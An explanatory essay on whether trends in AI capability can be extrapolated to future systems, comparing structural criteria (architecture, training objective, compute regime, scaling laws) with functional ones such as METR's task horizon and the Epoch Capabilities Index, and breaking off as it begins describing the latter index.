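# Structural and functional criteria for counting future AI systems as continuous with present ones

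## What does it mean to count a future AI system as the same kind as today's?

Researchers often forecast progress in artificial intelligence by testing each year's leading systems, fitting a line through the scores, and extending that line to predict what later systems will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes this as the practice of Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that track trends in computing power and AI capabilities.

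The line is a guide to a later system only if that system belongs with the ones whose scores produced it. AI developers change their methods every few years, so a forecaster has to say what "belongs with" means. One option is to include a later system if it has the same internal design or if its makers trained it in the same way. The other is to judge it by performance and ignore how it was built. The two criteria give much the same list for most leading systems of the past few years, but the lists differ when a forecast reaches far enough ahead for the design to change.

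### How developers build a current system

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. Most of the leading models share one architecture (the arrangement of computations inside a model), the transformer. Its distinctive feature is an "attention" mechanism, which gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the word being processed. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word in vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. The training objective, which is the quantity that training optimises, is at this stage the accuracy of next-word prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey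 by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has a broad stock of information but is not yet specialised for any particular use.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises poor ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. This stage produces reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. They use more computation ("compute") in both training and use. Finally, developers add a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. ChatGPT, for example, is a system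 that combines the model GPT-5 with web access and other components.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, performance rose until about the end of 2024 mainly because developers made models larger and used more data and compute for pretraining. Since January 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from using extra compute when the models are run. So "today's systems" already includes systems from before and after a change in how developers improve performance.

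### The inference and its steps

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a statistical model to put results from different tests on one scale of capability, contains a clean specimen of the inference. The paper takes the models that were the best available at their release, finds the trend in their scores, and extends it to about 4.4 units in October 2028. That is a gain of 1.8 units in three years, double the distance between OpenAI's models GPT-4o and GPT-5. The paper itself calls the forecast naive. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is this:

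1. The systems observed so far show a regularity: the best score has risen with time along a steady line.
2. The leading system of October 2028 will belong to the same class as those systems.
3. So the leading system of October 2028 will probably score close to the extended line.

A statistical syllogism is an old form of argument: most members of a class have some property, this thing is a member, so this thing probably has the property. Logicians call the class the reference class, meaning the set of cases whose observed record is used to predict a new one.

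Step 1 covers systems that somebody has tested, but step 3 concerns one that nobody has built, so the regularity has to hold across the whole class, including its untested members. Philosophers call a class projectible when its observed members give reason to expect the same of the unobserved ones. If a class is not projectible, a system's membership in it gives a forecaster no basis for a prediction. Step 2 is also incomplete, because the 2028 system will belong to many classes and the steps do not specify which one to use.

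### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn set out the difficulty in the nineteenth century with an example from insurance. John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Venn invented these figures, but they could both be true. Smith belongs to both groups, so the figures support opposite predictions about him. Figures for English consumptives would settle the matter, but the insurer has none.

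The problem is milder when one class sits inside another. Smith is an animal, a human being and an Englishman, and the insurer can move to narrower classes, whose members resemble Smith more closely, until there are too few recorded cases to trust. English people and consumptives overlap, but neither group contains the other, so the insurer can't narrow from one to the other. A sensible insurer would guess that the state of a man's lungs has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. Venn agreed, and pointed out that the insurer gets this medical knowledge from outside the tables.

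Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, because dividing a class can improve predictions. If an event happens in half the cases in a class, a person who always bets on it wins 50 per cent of the bets. If the class is then divided into equal halves, and the event happens in a quarter of the cases in one half and three quarters in the other, betting against it in the first half and on it in the second wins 75 per cent. Dividing patients by the first letter of their names would not improve predictions, because the frequencies would be the same in each group.

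Reichenbach's advice helps where more data can be had for a narrower class, but it does not tell Smith's insurer which of two crossing classes to prefer today. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises because one can classify the same case in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. The obvious remedy, using whatever class captures all the relevant evidence, is circular because, as Hájek (2023) remarks in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, it is unclear which evidence is relevant until one already has some probabilities.

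An AI system, like Smith, belongs to many classes at once. A leading model of 2026 is a transformer, a language model, a reasoning model, a product of one of a few companies, and a program that can finish certain long pieces of software work. None of these descriptions is more official than the others. Reichenbach's two criteria, a narrow class and reliable statistics, also favor different choices here. The class of reasoning models is narrower than the class of language models, and probably closer to whatever comes next, but its record is short, so a forecaster who wants a long record has to include the older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the arrival of reasoning models as a paradigm shift, and every model that raised the frontier after the paper's dividing date of October 2024 is a reasoning model.

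Grouping can change the shape of a forecast as well as its slope. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that the complexity of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which is exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models base capabilities and reasoning capabilities separately, and concludes from METR's data that growth is levelling off or perhaps linear. Newer measurements will support or weaken that conclusion, but someone has to decide whether to fit one curve or two before adding them to either.

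### Structural and functional criteria

Under a structural criterion, systems are the same kind when they share an architecture, training objective or compute regime. The compute regime is how much computation goes into a system and how its makers divide it among pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the model. A forecaster can require one of these three features or all of them, and the choice changes which systems count as the same kind.

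A functional criterion counts systems as the same kind based on what they can do, regardless of what they consist of. It needs a measure of capability, such as task horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

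The inference becomes circular if the functional criterion requires a system to lie on the trend line. Step 2 would then contain step 3, and the forecast could never fail, because any system that missed the line would be excluded from the class. The criterion must therefore be weaker, requiring, for example, that a system can attempt the same tasks and that its horizon falls within a range the forecaster fixes in advance. The range must be wide because the forecast is about growth, but a wide range includes systems that have little else in common.

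The existing record gives little reason to prefer a functional criterion over a structural one, because nearly the same systems satisfy both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* traces a trend through models that led the field in performance at release. Those models are also mostly transformers that were first trained to predict the next word. A steady rise in their scores is therefore a trend among both high performers and transformers, and a forecaster cannot tell from the scores which of these groups to use when extending the trend to future systems.

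### Four hypothetical systems

Imagined cases can separate what the record keeps together. Four of them will do:

- **System A** is a transformer ten times larger than today's largest, with the training unchanged.
- **System B** is a transformer that gets most of its training through reinforcement learning.
- **System C** is not a transformer, but it learns by next-word prediction.
- **System D** has a new architecture and a new training objective, and its task horizon happens to fall on the trend line.

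Researchers take the possibilities at both ends of the list seriously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including scaling existing methods and shifting to a new paradigm. The table classifies each system under each version of the structural criterion and under a functional criterion based on task horizon.

| System | Architecture | Training objective | Compute regime | Task horizon |
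|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same kind | Same kind | Same division of compute, larger amount | Same kind if its horizon falls in the range |
| B | Same kind | Different kind | Different kind | Same kind if its horizon falls in the range |
| C | Different kind | Same kind | Open: the description does not fix it | Same kind if its horizon falls in the range |
| D | Different kind | Different kind | Open: the description does not fix it | Same kind |

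System A is the easy case, except that it falls outside the class if "same compute regime" means the same amount of compute. Under that strict reading, almost every new leading model would fall outside too, leaving a forecaster with no class to extrapolate from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes only fifteen to twenty months.

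The structural criterion gives no single answer for B and C. B keeps the architecture of current systems and changes the objective, while C keeps the objective and changes the architecture, so anyone who holds that structure decides the matter still has to say which part of structure counts. Both cases are also matters of degree. Current systems already get some reinforcement learning, so B differs from them in how large a share of training it makes up, and a defender of the objective-based rule would have to name the share at which a system leaves the class. C matches current systems in pretraining, but the case doesn't specify what happens to the model afterwards.

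A rule based on architecture or objective excludes D, but one based on task horizon includes it.

Anyone with the design documents can fill in the structural columns before the system runs, but somebody has to test the system to fill in the last column, task horizon. That is why A, B and C get only a conditional answer there. This is awkward for forecasters, who want to know whether the record applies to a system before it exists.

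### Resemblance and evidence

People arguing about such cases tend to conflate two questions: whether the next system resembles today's systems, and whether the record of today's systems is evidence about the next one. They often treat a yes to the first as a yes to the second, but the answers can differ.

System A resembles its predecessors about as closely as a new system can. But the trend it is supposed to continue is over dates, and a system's design does not determine when it arrives. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its trend line could bend if growth in training compute slows or if AI systems speed up AI research. If compute growth slows, A might arrive in 2031 rather than in 2028 as forecast. It would be the same transformer in either year, but only the 2028 arrival would fit the forecast. The extrapolation can fail despite the close resemblance because the trend depended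 on budgets and supply chains as well as on what the systems were like.

Past systems can also be informative about later ones that hardly resemble them. Genewein and colleagues report that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. A 1960s computer and a present-day AI chip have little design in common, yet the early part of that trend predicted the later part well. A defender of structural criteria could reply that both machines run on transistors and so share a structure, if it is described coarsely enough. This reply has some force, but it also means that whether two systems count as having the same structure depends on how much detail the description includes, and a forecaster can adjust the detail after seeing the result.

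Whether a record counts as evidence also depends on what one wants to predict. John Smith's tuberculosis helps predict how he will fare in Madeira but hardly helps predict whether he will pay his premiums on time. Somebody has already measured D's task horizon, so there is no need to forecast it. We don't know whether the task horizons of D's successors will grow at the same rate as the transformers' did, or whether other recorded facts about the transformers, such as the kinds of mistake they make, also hold for D. One point on the line is weak evidence for either, since a system can fall on the line by coincidence.

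## What do structural criteria count as the same kind?

Shared structure is useful to a forecaster only if it makes a new system predictable from old ones. It does this for one quantity, the loss, which is the error that training reduces. Developers train a series of small models by the same recipe, fit a curve to their losses, and use the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. These curves, called scaling laws, are the best evidence for grouping systems by structure.

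### A prediction from a scaling law

The quantity is pretraining loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is lower the more probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

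L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by using a finite model, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. Each tenfold increase in N divides the second term by a fixed number, and the third term shrinks in the same way as D grows.

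The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the coloured dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Hoffmann and colleagues built a model called Chinchilla to test their results. It has 70 billion parameters and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants the formula gives

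L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

which corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. An older model, Gopher, had the same compute budget but spent it differently, on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00, so the smaller model should be the better one. It was, on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla is also more than four times the size of the largest model in the fit, so the comparison tested the formula outside the range of its data.

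| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla scaled up tenfold | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Both sets of constants rank the models in the same order. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to a fitting routine that stopped too early and to rounding in the published numbers. They also objected to a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reexamined the same figure and found an interval more than forty times wider. The main conclusion that parameters and tokens should grow together still held.

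The last row of the table matters most to a forecaster. The two sets of constants come from overlapping data, yet their predictions differ by 0.05 at Chinchilla's size and by 0.08 at ten times that size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted. So even within the class, the record is a poorer guide to systems further away in scale.

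Hoffmann and colleagues also held much constant. Every model in the fit was a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. Every model learned by next-token prediction from the same kind of text, drawn from a corpus with more tokens than any run used, and the researchers matched the learning-rate schedule (how quickly the size of the weight adjustments shrinks) to the length of each run. The formula predicts only pretraining loss. Predicting whether a model with a loss of 1.89 can finish a day's worth of programming requires a second relation, between loss and task horizon, which has its own conditions.

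### Architecture

A forecaster who groups systems by architecture can count transformers with many different designs as the same kind. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. At a constant number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. "Transformer" is therefore a reasonable class for predicting loss, even though it includes models with quite different shapes.

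A change to a different family of architectures is the harder test. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks that process a text one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but worse on later ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how this gap changes with scale. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss, the part above E, falls in proportion to C^−p for LSTMs and to C^−q for transformers, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM then needs

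k × C^(q/p − 1)

times as much compute, where k is a constant. If p and q are equal, the multiple is the same at every scale, and a forecaster can convert one family's record into the other's with a single number. If q is larger, the multiple keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending their curves to the compute budgets of 2017, they estimated a gap of about 77 times. By contrast, when they took a modern transformer and undid four of the improvements made since 2017, the scaling exponent barely changed. Those improvements had reduced the compute needed for training by roughly the same factor at every scale tested.

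This is good evidence that the boundary of the transformer family marks a real difference in how models scale. A forecaster who extended the LSTM curve in 2017 could have been right about LSTMs but badly wrong about language models. However, the experiments are small, with no model above 30 million parameters, and the figure for 2017 is an extrapolation. Researchers have also put far less effort into finding the best way to scale LSTMs than into doing the same for transformers, so the gap might shrink with better tuning.

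Results for other architectures are less clear-cut. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) studied an updated recurrent design at up to 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, far beyond the scale of the LSTM experiments, and reports that it reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. Sepp Hochreiter, a co-author, co-invented the original LSTM, so the team has a stake in the result. If the result holds up, recurrent networks do not all share one scaling curve, since the original LSTM falls further behind transformers with scale while xLSTM is ahead of them.

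The general form of the law does seem to carry over between families. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) finds the same set of laws across several deep-network architectures and datasets, but with exponents that depend on the details. A forecaster can therefore expect some power law for a new architecture, but still needs runs of the new system at several sizes to find out which one.

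### Training objective

Grouping systems by training objective means holding fixed what the model has to predict, but in practice the forecaster also has to hold the training text fixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the test text had a limited effect on the trend: loss was higher on other kinds of text by a roughly constant amount, but it improved in step with loss on the training text. Changing the training text can have a larger effect. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on text from a series of progressively simpler language models, and the scaling exponents shifted steadily as the text got simpler. The architecture and objective stayed the same, so a forecaster who groups systems by objective alone would miss this change.

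Diffusion language models allow a cleaner comparison because most are transformers, so the training objective changes while the broad architecture stays the same. They learn to restore text that the training procedure has corrupted, for example by masking some words, and do not have to predict tokens from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the best model size and amount of data grow with compute at about the same rates as for ordinary language models. But at any given compute budget, the best diffusion model is smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule prescribes and needs 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data.

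*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports different scaling rates. In its experiments, with models of 25 to 570 million parameters, the best model size grew faster with compute than published laws for ordinary language models imply. The paper also suggests that one variant, which replaces words at random instead of masking them, might eventually overtake ordinary training. This is more a conjecture than a measurement, because it relies on an earlier study's finding that masked diffusion and ordinary models scale comparably.

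Researchers are still settling how large the gap is. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the curve for ordinary models as a baseline and looks for differences in exponent and for constant-factor gaps. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines one such factor, which an earlier study found by extending the diffusion curve until it reached the ordinary model's loss. The paper explains that this estimate is fragile because, in the new experiments, that point lies several times beyond the largest training run, where a little noise in the exponent would change the answer a lot. It instead measures how little compute an ordinary model needs to match a diffusion model, which keeps the comparison inside the measured range.

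This change of objective seems to shift the curve more than it changes its form. That gives some support to forecasters who group systems by architecture, but the support is limited because diffusion models still learn by predicting text. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change because the formula for pretraining loss has no term for reward.

### Compute regime

The third version holds fixed how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Scaling laws depend on this division more than their smooth curves suggest. The two best-known studies both examined transformers with the same objective, but they disagreed about how to divide compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more text, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times.

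Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of their models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice, or something close to it, and trained a generation of very large models on about 300 billion tokens each.

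Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much a developer would lose by following the older rule exactly. The two rules perform about equally well within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but they diverge beyond it, and at a typical large budget of 2023 the newer rule gives a 3.7-fold saving. Small runs therefore could not have exposed the older rule's flaw. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which describes a literature review by a team at the University of Chicago, similarly concludes that the largest algorithmic advances in the field's history did not simply scale up from small versions, and that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm them.

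A system could leave the class in several ways. A developer who runs out of fresh text has to repeat old text, but the formula counts a repeated token the same as a new one. A developer can also move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or to running the finished model for longer on each question, as leading developers have done since late 2024. Total compute may then stay on its old trend while the formula covers a shrinking share of it.

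### LeCun's boundary

Scaling laws predict from structure that a trend will continue, but Yann LeCun argues from structure that one will stop short. LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta, and now chairs AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that the industry has invested hundreds of billions on the expectation that large language models (LLMs) will reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

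LeCun's main reasons concern the training objective and the data. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he explains that predicting the next word is manageable because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give each word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A system meant to understand the physical world should therefore learn a simplified representation of it that omits unpredictable details, and make its predictions within that representation. With such a "world model", the system could also plan by working out the results of an action before taking it. LeCun thinks pure language models cannot do this.

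Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes his estimate that all public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the amount of visual information a child takes in during the first four years of life. He concludes from this comparison that text alone is not enough.

An older argument of LeCun's is that errors compound as an answer gets longer. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that chance halves about every 70 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. A system that can check a step and try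 again breaks the last assumption, and a model with some chance of recovery at each step may not fail exponentially. An early reply, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, held that models' success with written-out reasoning had already refuted the argument. That seems right about the formula, because reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer and would almost never be correct if they couldn't recover from errors.

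The arguments about data and planning are harder to dismiss. They also show how a structural criterion, unlike a trend, can give a reason to expect a break before it appears in any score. If LeCun is right, scores on language-based tasks could rise for years and we could still learn little from them about robots. According to the Hindustan Times, he names code, mathematics and law as areas where language models are strong. So his position is compatible with a long further rise in task horizons for software work. It conflicts only with forecasts that use that rise to predict human-level ability in general.

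In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. None met Epoch's standard for employees. This is evidence against treating a top score as human-level performance, but it gives little support to LeCun's explanation, because a model can fall short at office work for reasons unrelated to the physical world.

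A more awkward problem for LeCun's claim about language models is that it is unclear which systems it covers. Some current systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes these as "no longer pure LLMs", which may be right. But if a system that combines a language model with search and reinforcement learning someday reached human level, he could say that it was no longer a language model and keep his claim. The claim is testable only if he specifies in advance which systems count.

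### How detailed should the description be?

Forecasters who expect the trend to continue have the same problem, because every new generation changes something. Mixture-of-experts layers, for example, split part of the network into many sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. A model can then have a huge number of parameters but use only a small share of them for each token, so it matters whether N in the formula counts all the parameters or only the active ones. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, where the two counts are the same.

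Longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) causes a less obvious problem. Researchers usually estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, which leaves out most of the cost of attention. Kaplan and colleagues note that the omission is harmless while the model's width is well above one twelfth of its context length. They trained mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens, one twelfth of which is about 85, and some of their models had a width of 4,288. For a context of a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000. A developer who lengthens the context enough therefore changes what "training compute" means in the forecaster's data.

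Reinforcement learning changes both the objective and how compute is divided. If any one of these changes is enough to remove a system from the class, no leading model belongs with its predecessors and there is no trend to extend. If none is, the class is something like "large neural networks trained on a lot of data". That class would include LSTMs, whose record gave the wrong slope for transformers.

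The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster finds any progress to extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a sequence of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. These models are about twice as efficient as dense transformers at every scale, so their advantage over dense transformers does not grow. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with compute. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who attributes the 63 per cent growth to a stream of new ideas will extrapolate from design improvements that nobody has made.

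Their experiments suggest a principled way to choose the level of detail. A change that shifts the scaling curve by a constant factor can stay within the class, with an adjustment for that factor, while a change that alters the exponent starts a new class. By this test, the transformer improvements after 2017 stay within one class, but the step from LSTMs to transformers starts a new one. However, somebody has to train the new design at several sizes before the forecaster can classify it, and small runs may not reveal a difference that matters at large scale. The test also makes performance part of the definition, so the criterion is no longer purely structural. And because exponents vary with the training text, both designs have to be trained on the same text, which is rarely possible with commercial models.

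### Undisclosed designs

Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish detailed architectures or the amount of compute they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that only IBM and Writer revealed the compute for their final training run, and neither makes the models at the top of the capability rankings. Companies disclosed the least about compute for the most compute-intensive models, which are the ones forecasters most want to classify. Somewhat more companies disclosed data size, but still only five (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer).

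This is no obstacle inside a company, where engineers know N, D and the division of compute and can fit curves to their own runs. Outsiders have to estimate compute from evidence such as the number of chips and the length of training, and often have only a general description of the model. That may be enough to establish that a system is some kind of transformer, but seldom that its makers divided compute as they did last year. An outsider might also infer compute from how well the model performs, but then the supposedly structural classification rests on a capability measure and can't serve as an independent check on a capability forecast.

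### Systems A to D

Scaling laws best suit **System A**, the transformer ten times larger than today's largest, but the forecast still depends on what "training unchanged" means. If the developer of a Chinchilla-like model increases both parameters and training tokens tenfold, the corrected formula predicts that the loss will fall from 1.97 to 1.89. If only the parameters increase tenfold, the predicted loss is 1.93, and the number of tokens per parameter drops from 20 to 2. This second version uses ten times the original compute but divides it differently between parameters and tokens, so a strict compute-regime rule would put it in another class. All these predictions become less reliable for models far larger than Chinchilla, because the formula must be extrapolated further.

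**System B**, which gets most of its training from reinforcement learning, is a transformer like its predecessors, but the scaling laws described here cover only its pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their study and note that its benefits may also depend on scale. A forecaster who puts B in the class because of its architecture therefore needs separate evidence about reinforcement learning.

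We have a better but still incomplete basis for forecasting **System C**, which learns by next-word prediction but is not a transformer. Its loss will probably follow a power law, but the constants may differ from a transformer's. Using the transformer constants would have underestimated the loss of an old LSTM and, if Beck and colleagues are right, overestimated that of an xLSTM. System C's developer could find its constants with a series of training runs, but an outsider would have to wait for the developer to publish them.

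**System D** shares neither architecture nor objective with the systems in the record, so a structural forecaster would set that record aside, even though D's task horizon falls on the trend line. The structural criterion is clearest in this case, but outsiders are also least able to apply it here. If D's developer publishes test results but keeps the design secret, nobody outside the company can tell D from a transformer.

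## How does task horizon classify a system, and does it ignore architecture?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's task horizon, which turns a system's test results into one number. Forecasters can use it for any system they can test, even one whose design is secret. Its formula has no term for architecture, but the tasks, scaffolds and scoring rules used to produce the results may favour some designs over others.

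### How METR calculates a horizon

The method needs a set of tasks, a difficulty rating for each task, and a record of how often each system completes it. The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours and covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In one of these, which takes a person about 56 minutes, the system has to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that uses them to change data into another format. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task.

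A task's difficulty rating is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from contractors and some of its own staff. For most tasks, the rating is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no human timing.

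Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold that lets it run Python code and shell commands. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, and fits this formula to the results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fit produces two numbers for each system, h and β. The 50 per cent horizon, h, is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is one half, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope, β, measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

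Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, with natural logarithms. For a 15-minute task, log h − log t is ln 4, and σ(ln 4) is 4/5, so the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A second system with the same horizon but β = 0.5 has that success rate only when the task takes 3.75 minutes, the value of t at which 0.5 × ln(60/t) = ln 4.

| Human time for the task | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
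|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

A chart of 50 per cent horizons puts both systems at the same height, but the one with β = 1 is the better choice for handing over 15-minute jobs. The one with β = 0.5 matters more to someone worried about what a system might occasionally manage in a task that would take a human two days.

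The models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not differ this much. Their 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, drops β. He assumes that a system has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work, so that p = 2^(−t/h). Every system with a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes then has an 80 per cent horizon of about 19 minutes. By eye, this simpler curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic one, although Ord did no formal comparison.

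Human success rates did not follow Ord's curve. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he notes that pooling testers of different skill would also flatten the curve. If the first explanation is right, a future AI system that recovered from its mistakes as people do could have the same 50 per cent horizon as a transformer but very different success rates on shorter and longer tasks.

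### From horizons to a trend

To get a trend, METR takes the models that were at the frontier when their developers released them and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log h = a + b × release date

With natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate the horizon grows about 3.4 times a year. It rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3, and appears to have grown faster since 2024.

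On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

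Some critics think the method itself produces the straight line. *How to game the METR plot* shows that one can recover nearly the same trend from each model's overall accuracy and the task lengths, without knowing which tasks the model got right. It argues that the logistic formula makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give the same result. The employee said the trend is exponential because METR spread its tasks roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, and because raw scores have risen at a steady rate.

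The reply answers the charge of tautology, because raw scores could have stalled but did not. It also shows how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Another commenter points out that o3 got about 66 per cent of the tasks right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about 75 per cent, and that this nine-point gain roughly tripled the horizon. With a different spread of task lengths, the same gain would have increased the horizon by more or less.

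### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its index rests on the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts a system's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α · (C − D))

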